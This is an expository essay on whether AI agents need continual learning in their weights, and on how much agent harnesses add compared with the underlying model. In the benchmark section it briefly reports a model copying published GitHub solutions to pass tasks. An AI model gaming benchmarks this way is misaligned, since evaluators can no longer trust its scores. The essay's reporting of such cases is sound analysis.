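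Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will manage it, however good the instructions become. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. He also thought that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

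The analogy is persuasive about the saxophone but less so about editing. The students in the story are beginners, and a page of text can't train their lips and fingers. An LLM already writes fluently and can act directly on a written correction. In Patel's own experience, after the model had seen a rewrite of one bad paragraph, its suggestions for the next were good. Patel complained that this understanding was gone by the end of the session, but a program could have saved the drafts and rewrites and loaded them the next time. At 10,000 tokens a session, a million-token window has room for 100 sessions. Patel's complaint about compaction is harder to answer. Claude Code would undo an optimisation that had taken effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

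In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised the more basic objection that LLMs learn from records of what people said in a given situation, while an animal learns from what happens after it acts. He argued that continual learning requires some way to tell, during ordinary life, whether an action was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, but Sutton sees no equivalent in a conversation. In his view, an LLM has no goal in the outside world, and it does not change when the user's reply differs from what it would have guessed.

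Patel replied that models revise their approach partway through a chain of thought, and that training on mathematics problems gives them a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning because its rules are known, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world behaves.

Later results count against part of this. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with frozen weights by working out the rules from the results of its own moves. It learned from consequences well enough to finish a puzzle. But a puzzle is much shorter than a job, and once the text is no longer in its context, Astra is no better at puzzles than before.

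Sutton gave a better argument in 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at the company Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so whatever an agent has learned is a rough approximation. An agent should therefore keep adjusting its approximation to the part of the world it is in. No amount of training beforehand can do this, since nobody knows in advance which part that will be. Sutton thinks it absurd to expect expert work from a system that has stopped learning.

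This is a good reason to keep learning, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights, since an agent can also adapt to its surroundings by keeping notes. Javed accepts that some of what an agent learns can stay in its context, but argues that the weights must also be able to change. Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first but learn to over two or three years by watching their feet, and a written reminder to look down would not have been enough.

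The technology analyst Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery in September 2026, defined AGI as "AI that learns continuously" and therefore denied that GPT-6 Astra qualified. Thompson had been using Claude Fable 5, whose training data ended in January, to plan a home server. Memory chips had become much more expensive by August, and Claude kept getting the cost wrong and advising Thompson to wait for prices to fall.

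A web search can correct an old price, so the example is weak evidence that weights must change. The advice to wait is more interesting because it suggests that expectations from training can persist even after the user has explained the new situation. Thompson also considered the argument that AGI had arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, whose note files serve as a crude memory. He rejected it but added that the distinction might not matter in practice, because people have achieved so much by writing things down.

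The education writer Stephen Downes argues in *What is agent memory?* (2026) that in people "the model is the memory", meaning that the brain never stops training and has no separate store to read and write, apart from sticky notes and textbooks. The brain evidently stores events and skills in partly separate ways, however. After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still got better at tracing a star in a mirror, without remembering the practice sessions. Although both kinds of memory involve changes in the brain itself, as Downes maintains, a designer could still reasonably store an agent's memories of events in a file and its skills in the weights.

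### Long contexts, written memories and retraining

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doesn't dispute that deployed models have fixed weights, but when Patel asked him in February 2026 whether continual learning was necessary, he said it may not be. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, summarizes his view that the difference between LLMs and human learners is an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter. On this view, training on a huge range of text and tasks gives the model general skills before it starts any job, and a long context supplies what is particular to that job, so the model needs to learn much less at work than a person who has read far less.

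Patel had argued against the first half of this in a December 2025 essay. According to the excerpt in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, labs were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not near if they won't. He added that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

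The dilemma can be avoided for skills that many users share. Rehearsing Excel for years would be wasteful for one employee, but a lab trains the skill once and copies it to every user, so slow, expensive learning can make economic sense. This doesn't help with knowledge specific to one employer, such as a podcast host's taste in clips. For that, Amodei's argument depends entirely on the context window, and the 21 million tokens of a six-month job don't fit in any current one.

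Some users find that notes can now substitute for learning. The software developer Manton Reece agrees with Thompson's definition of AGI but calls LLM memory "almost indistinguishable from learning" (Reece, 2026). Reece's memory folder for OpenAI's Codex had grown to 7 megabytes of small text files. At about four characters per token, that is 1.75 million tokens, far more than fits in Astra's context window, so the effect must depend on finding the right notes. This is one person's impression, and Reece did not measure whether Codex's work improved or whether Codex only remembered more about the projects.

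Another reply is that developers can retrain often. According to Javed, the company behind the code editor Cursor already does this by collecting data from many users of its autocomplete feature and updating the model on the whole batch. In a response to Patel's 2025 essay, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario expected fine-tuning to happen every week and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs.

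Daily updates to the weights would make retraining hard to distinguish from continual learning. An agent would keep a lesson from Tuesday morning in its notes until that night and have it in its weights on Wednesday. Javed objects that everyone gets the same updates, so a user who wants to teach the model something specific must compete with 100,000 others who want something else. For example, one host's preference for long pauses would be lost when the updates average over all users.

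Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel, doubts that reinforcement learning differs in kind from how people learn at work. People notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. An AI could do the same, but currently does it worse because it judges its own work less reliably, especially once it is training to satisfy that judgement, and because it learns less from each example. Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

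### Patel's change of forecast

Until the middle of 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics models do best, since a lab can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient without a theory of why it works.

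In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, Patel still holds that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Patel writes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". Patel now expects AI that is narrowly good at AI research to close this gap in continual learning. Such AI would compress as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting systems would be generally capable in the way people are.

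The *AI 2027* author had made a similar prediction in reply to Patel's essay in 2025, writing that automated programmers would come first and speed up research, and that flexible learning on the job would follow within the year. On this view, frozen weights are a problem for AI researchers to solve and no longer a reason to expect a long delay. But the prediction also implies that today's models could reach general intelligence only through successors that learn differently, or at least better.

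### Catastrophic forgetting

If changing the weights would help, why not change them after every correction? Ordinary training nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the new example:

new θ = θ − η × gradient of the error

Here η is the step size. The same weights also hold everything else the network has learned, and the formula does not account for this. Javed describes how updating a whole model on one example after another ruins its earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

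A network with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose the output is w₁ × a + w₂ × b for an input (a, b), and the weights are (1, 0). The network has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1, and it does. Now a new example arrives, in which the input (1, 1) should give 0. The network gives 1. The squared error has a gradient of (2, 2), so a step of size 0.25 moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5):

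| Weights | Old lesson (should be 1) | New lesson (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before the update | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.5), after an ordinary update | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, −1), changing only w₂ | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary update fits the network to the new lesson but half erases the old one, even though some set of weights would satisfy both. This happens because the update spreads the correction evenly.

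The usual protection is to train on many old and new examples together, so that no single one dominates. Cursor can do this because it has many users. An agent with one employer gets a single stream of experience, and if it has to retrain on a large sample of its original training data for every lesson, learning takes a lot of computation.

Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The first part of the proposed cure gives every weight its own step size, which the network learns from experience. Most weights would barely move, and a new lesson would change only the few that ought to change, as in the last row of the table. The second part is continual backprop, an algorithm Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature*. A network's initial random weights give training a variety of possible features to build on, but training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backprop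 keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful.

For LLMs, this is still a plan. Sutton hopes to make the combination work in the next couple of years. Javed adds that a lab could not apply it to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes while it learns everything else.

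### Small sets of added weights

A less ambitious remedy leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, each large matrix W in the network gets a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. The podcast could have its own correction, which would address Javed's complaint about sharing a model with 100,000 other people. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly.

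However, the correction can still interfere with other abilities while it is active, and each new round of training can overwrite what the model learned in the last one. Keeping a separate correction for each lesson avoids the overwriting but brings back the problem of retrieval, because the system must choose the right one.

Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, proposes producing such corrections without a training run. A second, compact network reads what the user has supplied and generates the low-rank change from a code. The system keeps an estimate of this code, with its uncertainty, and updates it with each new piece of evidence in the session, so the correction changes too. Information held this way takes up no room in the window, and the model doesn't have to reread it for every request. Hernández-Lobato argues that it may also generalise better than the same information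 in a prompt, which matters most for the video editor.

### Networks that change as they read

In test-time training, part of the network learns from the very text it is processing. Attention keeps a key and a value for every token. A test-time training layer instead has a small memory network M and trains it, at each token, to return the value v when given the key k:

error = |M(k) − v|²

new M = M − η × gradient of the error

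The memory stays the same size however long the text becomes. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the end of 2024, adds momentum and forgetting:

Sₜ = βₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ × gradient of the error at token t

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient measures surprise. It is zero when the memory already returns the right value, while a large error produces a large change in the memory. S carries some of the surprise forward, so that the tokens after a surprising one also affect the memory, and α sets how fast old content fades. The network computes α, β and η for each token. If α stayed at 0.001, 37 percent of an entry would remain after 1,000 tokens and almost nothing after 10,000, so α has to stay very low for the memory to retain anything from a long text.

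A network of this kind changes when something unexpected happens, which Sutton said LLMs fail to do. But the surprise is about the next piece of text, and the rule doesn't measure whether an action achieved a goal. Titans' memory also starts afresh with each text, so a program would have to save M and reload it to keep what Titans learned in January. The experiments did not test this over months. Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens, but the largest version had only 760 million parameters.

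Later designs have made similar trade-offs. Hope, which some of the same researchers presented in 2025, has memory blocks that update at different rates, so that slow blocks can keep what fast ones would overwrite. They tested it with up to 1.3 billion parameters. TTT-E2E, from the end of 2025, updates some of the model's ordinary layers as it reads. At 3 billion parameters, it used 128,000 tokens of context about as well as full attention did when predicting text, but it was far worse at finding one exact detail. One would expect this when a fixed number of weights has to compress everything, and it suggests that an agent with this kind of memory would still need a file for the location of the logo.

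### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the largest relevant result from 2026, Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. Without gradients or a new architecture, the model looked for the cause of its mistakes, edited the suspected weights and tested the result on practice problems. It submitted an edit only if those tests supported it.

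The edited model answered about 32 more of 490 unseen problems correctly, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. The work took hours on a single GPU. Accuracy rose throughout the first eight such sessions. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged one matrix in a copy of the model. The model located the damage and wrote replacement values using only mathematics problems in text, without seeing the original values. The repaired copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7 percent to 70 percent, which is 83 percent of the undamaged model's score. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made themselves worse.

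The image result is encouraging about side effects, because a repair based on one kind of problem carried over to a very different kind. It is less informative about whether a model could learn on the job. Each new edit replaced the previous one, so the eight sessions were successive attempts at a single improvement, whereas a person working as an editor has to learn one thing in January and another in February and keep both. The model also needed graded answers, and Greenblatt's point about self-judgement applies wherever nobody supplies them.

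### An experiment that could settle it

If notes are enough, an agent that takes notes should keep improving at new tasks for as long as one whose weights change. If the weights must change, the note-taking agent should stop improving once its experience no longer fits in the window, even if its notes and search are good.

An experiment could test whether the weights must change by giving four copies of one model the same six months of work, in the same order. One copy would keep a full log and searchable notes. Another would have no notes but would update a small set of added weights every night. A third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. Each month, researchers would test all four on new tasks that need the skills of the job, questions about past facts and events, and unrelated tasks to detect forgetting. Each copy would need the same total amount of computation, since reading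 notes uses some at every step and training uses a lot at once.

The result would be much easier to interpret if the experiment included another copy of the agent, given notes that human experts had written and selected for each task. If this copy matched the agent with changing weights, then ordinary notes failed because of how they were written or found, which better software could fix. If it still fell behind, that would support the point of Patel's saxophone example, that written notes can't replace practice.

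The tic-tac-toe studies each cover part of this experiment. Rada and Lisý improved GPT-5 nano with notes and no training, while Sha and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B by training it, without notes from its own games. Their results can't be compared because the models, opponents and measures all differ. Hernández-Lobato specifies a protocol that compares generated weights with in-context learning and retrieval, which is the right comparison, but it covers live sessions rather than a whole job. Nobody appears to have published the experiment over months of work. One obstacle is that each monthly test would need about 1,500 tasks per agent to reliably distinguish a 65 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. Greenblatt's suggestion would be an inexpensive way to start. Patel has years of transcripts and clips, with a record of how human editors changed them, and could train one copy of a model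 on that record and let another copy search it.

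## Tools and the surrounding program: how much they add

Someone editing a video has to open files and cut clips, but a language model can only write text. To act, it needs a harness, the surrounding program that reads its text and carries out the instructions in it. The harness gives the model a set of tools, most commonly a command line, a file editor and web search.

### The basic loop

Most agents work in roughly the way that *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* describes for Anthropic's programming agent:

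1. The program sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with text, a tool call or both. A tool call is a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its input, such as a command to run.
3. The program carries out the call on the user's computer.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends it all to the model again.
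5. The cycle repeats until the model has nothing left to do.

Suppose a user reports that an online shop charges the wrong tax. The model might search the code for the word "tax", read the three files that contain it, change one line and run the shop's tests. If a test fails, the error message enters the context window, and the model can try another change.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, reduce any harness to three procedures. C builds the context, U carries out actions, and T decides when to stop:

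context = C(state)

action = the model's reply to the context

new state = U(state, action)

The state includes the history, the files and any plan. Choosing which parts of the history to show the model is part of C, while running a command or summarising old text is part of U.

The loop gives the model a chance to recover from its mistakes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call. In the logs examined from three benchmarks, agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that used tools to check their answers were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed. An agent that understands a task is also more likely to check its answer, so checking may not account for all of that increase.

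### A sliding-tile puzzle

A tool can also replace reasoning that the model does badly. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala gave five models from early 2025 a board with six pieces and three empty squares, and asked for the fewest moves needed to get from the starting arrangement to the target one. A piece may move only into an empty square directly beside, above or below it.

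```
Start                    Target
Sun    Leaf    .         Snake  Star   Flower
Bell   Snake   Star      .      Sun    .
.      Flower  .         Leaf   .      Bell
```

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it had double-checked its solution, but its seventh move put Snake on Flower's square. Pieces then vanished from its diagrams and reappeared. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum.

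The true minimum is 15 moves, because Sun, Snake and Star must each travel at least two squares, and Leaf, Bell and Flower at least three. This solution has that length: Bell down, Snake left, Leaf down, Sun right, Snake up, Leaf left, Sun down, Star up, Star left, Flower right, Flower up twice, Bell right twice, Leaf down. No legal solution can have 30 moves, because the number of moves must be odd. If the squares alternate in colour like a chessboard, every legal move changes the colour under one piece, and exactly three pieces have to end on a different colour.

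In another conversation, Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When Sotala gave it the actual board in the next message, Claude wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. The program had at most 9!/3! = 60,480 arrangements to examine, which a computer can do in a moment, and it could track every piece without error.

Claude presumably could have run code in the first conversation too, but it needed a hint to do so. Sotala describes this as a common failure, where models can name the best method when asked but don't apply it. A standing instruction in the harness, such as "before solving a puzzle, decide whether a program would do it better", could supply the same hint every time. A proof that a system can compute anything by running code is therefore little guide to how well it will do, because the model still has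 to choose the right program.

### Gary Marcus and the leaked code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by including a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the leak a vindication in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. Marcus has argued for 25 years that AI needs to be neurosymbolic, combining neural networks with explicit rules like those early AI researchers wrote by hand.

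His evidence was a file called print.ts. He described it as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the centre of Claude Code, made up largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He argued that Anthropic had written these rules because a language model is too erratic to trust to match patterns exactly. He concluded that Claude Code owes its quality to combining these rules with a language model, not to scaling (training ever larger models).

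The file print.ts is probably not the kernel. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) places the core of the program in another file, query.ts, which contains a 1,729-line loop that takes the user's input, runs tools and returns the results to the model. Khare, who spent a day reading the code, also places the main loop there. Judging by its name, print.ts handles the --print option, which, according to Anthropic, runs Claude Code from scripts without an interactive screen and prints the final result. *The Snake That Ate Itself* treats the 3,167-line function as an example of poor engineering, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic code a mess.

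Marcus cited the wrong file, but that doesn't refute his argument, because query.ts is also hand-written symbolic code. Claude Code does combine a neural network with conventional software, but so does any chatbot, since some program has to run the network. Marcus's claim is interesting only if the rules account for much of what the agent can do. We can test this by running the same model with far fewer rules.

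### Simple harnesses against elaborate ones

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two harnesses it normally uses with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. One of METR's own harnesses, ReAct, is little more than the basic loop. In the other, Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies of the model propose actions, and further copies rate them. Claude Code and Codex both come with much longer instructions and with support for to-do lists. METR measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes about half the time.

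METR then resampled its results at random many times to see how often the ranking would change. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of these samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent with GPT-5. Neither comparison has a clear winner.

The commercial harnesses had some disadvantages in this test. They usually run with a person available to answer questions, but METR ran them alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR's adaptation of the two programs was also rough in places. To check whether Claude Code needed a larger token allowance, METR quadrupled it to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

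An even simpler harness does well on programming. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses 642 tasks from real software projects, and an agent succeeds if its changes pass tests it can't see. The researchers ran three models with public weights in three harnesses. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only the command line, and its developers describe it as a 100-line program. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

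| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The extra tools made almost no difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Both models scored close to 100 percent, which left little room for a difference, but the results were similar on the 51 hardest tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 43 of those with the single tool and 44 with each of the other setups. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, was affected by the choice of harness and did worst in Pi, which has more tools than mini-swe-agent.

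Changing the model while keeping the harness made a larger difference. With mini-swe-agent as the harness, Kimi K3 solved 88.2 percent of the hardest tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 52.9 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that the hand-written code explains the quality of the result. His more general point still holds, because even a harness with one tool lets the model use compilers, search programs and test suites, which are conventional symbolic software. The sliding-tile puzzle shows how much access to such software can matter.

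### Cases where the harness matters a great deal

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects many other comparisons that found large gaps. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of six leading models, whose scores in SEAL ranged from 41.0 to 45.9 percent.

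The original benchmark was unreliable, however. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of its 731 tasks, many of them because the tests checked for something that wasn't in the instructions. One leading model also copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those passes held up once the researchers blocked the site. The 114 lost passes amount to about 16 percentage points, so a difference in web access alone could produce a larger gap than the one between SEAL and Claude Code.

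The most striking gap comes from CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested models on it with their own harness, CORE-Agent. After a researcher, Nicholas Carlini, told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, they checked and published the comparison in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

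| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

With CORE-Agent, the newer Opus appears worse than the older one. With Claude Code, its score nearly doubles, and it rose to 95 percent after the team corrected grading errors. The team isn't sure why the newer model does so much better with Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the second explanation is right, part of the gain came from removing guidance, the opposite of what you would expect if models needed more structure.

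Kapoor and colleagues found more evidence that harnesses suit some models and not others. On a test of using websites, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. They also found that harnesses built for one benchmark scored higher than a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a set of programming tasks, though the specialised harnesses usually cost more.

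Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions that require web searches and reading files. He compared ReAct with two harnesses that make the model plan before it acts. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses, with ReAct the worst. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. The strongest Claude model gained the most from planning, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

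The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault interrupted, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two harnesses, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a harness that makes the model write a plan probably adds less when the model would have reasoned at length anyway.

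### Splitting the variance

Single comparisons can make the harness look decisive or irrelevant, depending on which one a person picks. Variance decomposition uses a whole grid of results and asks how much of the spread in scores comes from each source. Take two models in two harnesses, with these invented scores:

| | Plain harness | Elaborate harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 44 | 42 |
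| Model B | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Average | 50 | 58 | 54 |

The models' averages lie 12 points above and below the overall average of 54, and the harnesses' averages lie 4 points above and below it. If these effects simply added up, Model B in the elaborate harness would score 54 + 12 + 4 = 70. It scores 72 because the elaborate harness suits Model B better. The extra 2 points are the pairing effect, or interaction, and every cell in the table has one of 2 points in one direction or the other. Variance uses squares, so the model contributes 144 (88 percent of the total), the harness 16 (10 percent) and the pairing 4 (2 percent).

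These shares depend on which models are in the grid. If Model B scored 20 points less in both harnesses (40 and 52), switching harnesses would still change each model's score by as much as before. But the models' averages would be only 2 points from the overall average, so the harness's share would rise from 10 percent to 67 percent.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applied this idea to public results on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 programming tasks. He assumed that

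log-odds of success = model + harness + pairing − difficulty of the task

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. They are 0 when p is 50 percent. Subtracting the difficulty separates how good an agent is from how hard its tasks are.

Across all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53 percent of the variance in ability, the harness for 38 percent and the pairing for 9 percent. Bulut doesn't trust this split, because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. If a company runs its own model only in its own harness, the score doesn't show how much each contributed. He therefore kept only the 35 runs in which every model had been tried in at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models. In those runs, the model's share rose to 81 percent, while the harness's fell to 14 percent and the pairing's to 5 percent.

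Dan and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their comparison of three models in three harnesses, the model explained only 2.7 percent of the variance and the harness 0.3 percent. But they were splitting something else, namely whether each single attempt at each task passed or failed. Most of that has nothing to do with the agent's general ability. The difficulty of the task accounted for 32 percent, and another 65 percent came from which tasks a particular run happened to solve. Bulut removed task difficulty before he calculated his shares. If we set aside the same kinds of variation in the figures from Dan and colleagues, what remains is 2.65 percent for the model, 0.29 for the harness and 0.36 for the pairing, or 3.30 in total. As shares of that total, they look much like Bulut's:

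| Results | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, well-connected runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Dan and colleagues, rescaled | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks, rescaled | 71% | 15% | 15% |

The close match between 81 and 80 percent is partly luck. Dan and colleagues had only three models and measured passes and failures, whereas Bulut measured log-odds. Bulut also had only 35 runs, so the harness's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The Terminal-Bench result is firmer, with 143 runs and a plausible range of 4 to 14 percent.

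The harness's 14 percent share makes its effect look smaller than it is because the share is calculated from squared differences. In Bulut's well-connected runs, a harness one standard deviation better adds 0.92 to the log-odds of success. For an agent that solves half its tasks, that raises the success rate to about 72 percent. A model one standard deviation better adds 2.26, which raises the rate to about 91 percent. The effects are smaller on Terminal-Bench, where the better harness raises the rate from 50 to about 62 percent and the better model raises it to about 83 percent. The choice of model matters more, but the harness's effect is large enough to matter to anyone building a product.

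The choice of models to compare also explains much of the disagreement over harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim that the harness often matters more than the model, but only for long tasks and leading models of similar ability. When models are that close, even a modest harness effect will look large, as in the invented example. The researchers say their claim would be wrong if an experiment ran every model in every harness and found that changing the model moved the scores more than changing the harness.

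Wang and colleagues used that design with five open models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on all four kinds of task. On average, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variance, the harness for 12, the pairing of the two for 12 and differences between repeated runs for 18. But among three of the models, changing the harness mattered more than changing the model when the task was to find facts in long patient histories. All five models were fairly small, so defenders of the claim can still say that nobody has tested the leading models this way.

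### Accuracy for the price

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed data on 18 models in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found instead that the harness explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the model did. They started with a formula that predicts an agent's score from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding the identity of the harness to this formula improved its predictions more than adding the identity of the model.

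Controlling for price changes the question considerably. If a better model costs ten times as much to run, the formula attributes part of its advantage to the price. It attributes the whole saving to a harness that reaches the same answer with a tenth of the tokens. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. In a less extreme example from Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, with almost the same accuracy.

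These results are consistent if harnesses mainly affect how much work an agent needs to reach an answer, and models mainly affect whether it can reach one. But most of the specialised harnesses ran on a single benchmark, so Gundlach and colleagues had trouble separating the effect of a good harness from that of an easy benchmark. They also warn that a specialised harness might fail on other tasks.

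### Taking parts away

All of these studies compare one harness with another. Every harness in them has a loop, and nearly all have tools, so a small difference between Claude Code and ReAct doesn't show how a model would do without a loop or tools. Gundlach and colleagues say of their own results that many harnesses would look far better against a baseline without tool calls.

Wang and colleagues came closer by building a plain harness and switching off one part at a time. In one version the harness no longer summarised old text. In another the model lost its written plan, and in a third it had to search for each tool before using it. They limited each request to 65,536 tokens, so that long tasks would not fit without summaries. The table shows success rates with everything on, and the change in percentage points when a part was off:

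| | Browser tasks, Qwen3.6-35B | Browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B | Patient histories, Qwen3.6-35B | Patient histories, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 44% | 18% | 88% | 72% |
| No summaries | −39 | −17 | −12 | +6 |
| No written plan | 0 | −18 | −4 | −1 |
| Tools behind a search | 0 | −15 | −14 | −6 |

Summaries were vital for the browser tasks, because without them the history exceeded the context limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 attempts. The plan helped only GPT-OSS, which typically gave up after 63 turns without it, instead of 176. When the tools were hidden, the models found the right tool but called it in a way the harness rejected. Each column covers only 23 or 24 tasks, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

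The five full harnesses also differed more in whether the agent gave an answer than in how good its answers were. On the clinical calculations and the patient histories, the share of attempts that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the benefit of a good harness, at least for small models, is therefore that the model finishes more often.

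Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, removed the model instead. Their benchmark asks an agent to download trade records page by page from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit a clean list. The original harness handled failed downloads, duplicates and submission by itself. Claude and Kimi, another leading model, both scored 97.5 out of 100 with this harness, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

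The grading was also flawed because it checked the form of the submission and gave an invented list the same mark as the correct one. The researchers then left every decision to the model and compared its list with the true records. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0. Neither change alone was enough to separate the models. A harness can therefore add almost everything or almost nothing on the same task, depending on how many decisions its programmers made in advance. Making decisions in advance works for cleaning trade records, where the programmers knew what would go wrong, but it doesn't help with a problem nobody foresaw.

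Removing both the loop and the tools makes little sense on most agent benchmarks. For example, a model can't fix a software project it can't open. The comparison is fairer when the whole task fits in a prompt. Kapoor and colleagues report that earlier researchers tested several models without any harness on SciCode, a benchmark in which models write code to carry out scientific algorithms. In planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, beat the best conventional planner, so a bare model can do some hard, well-defined work.

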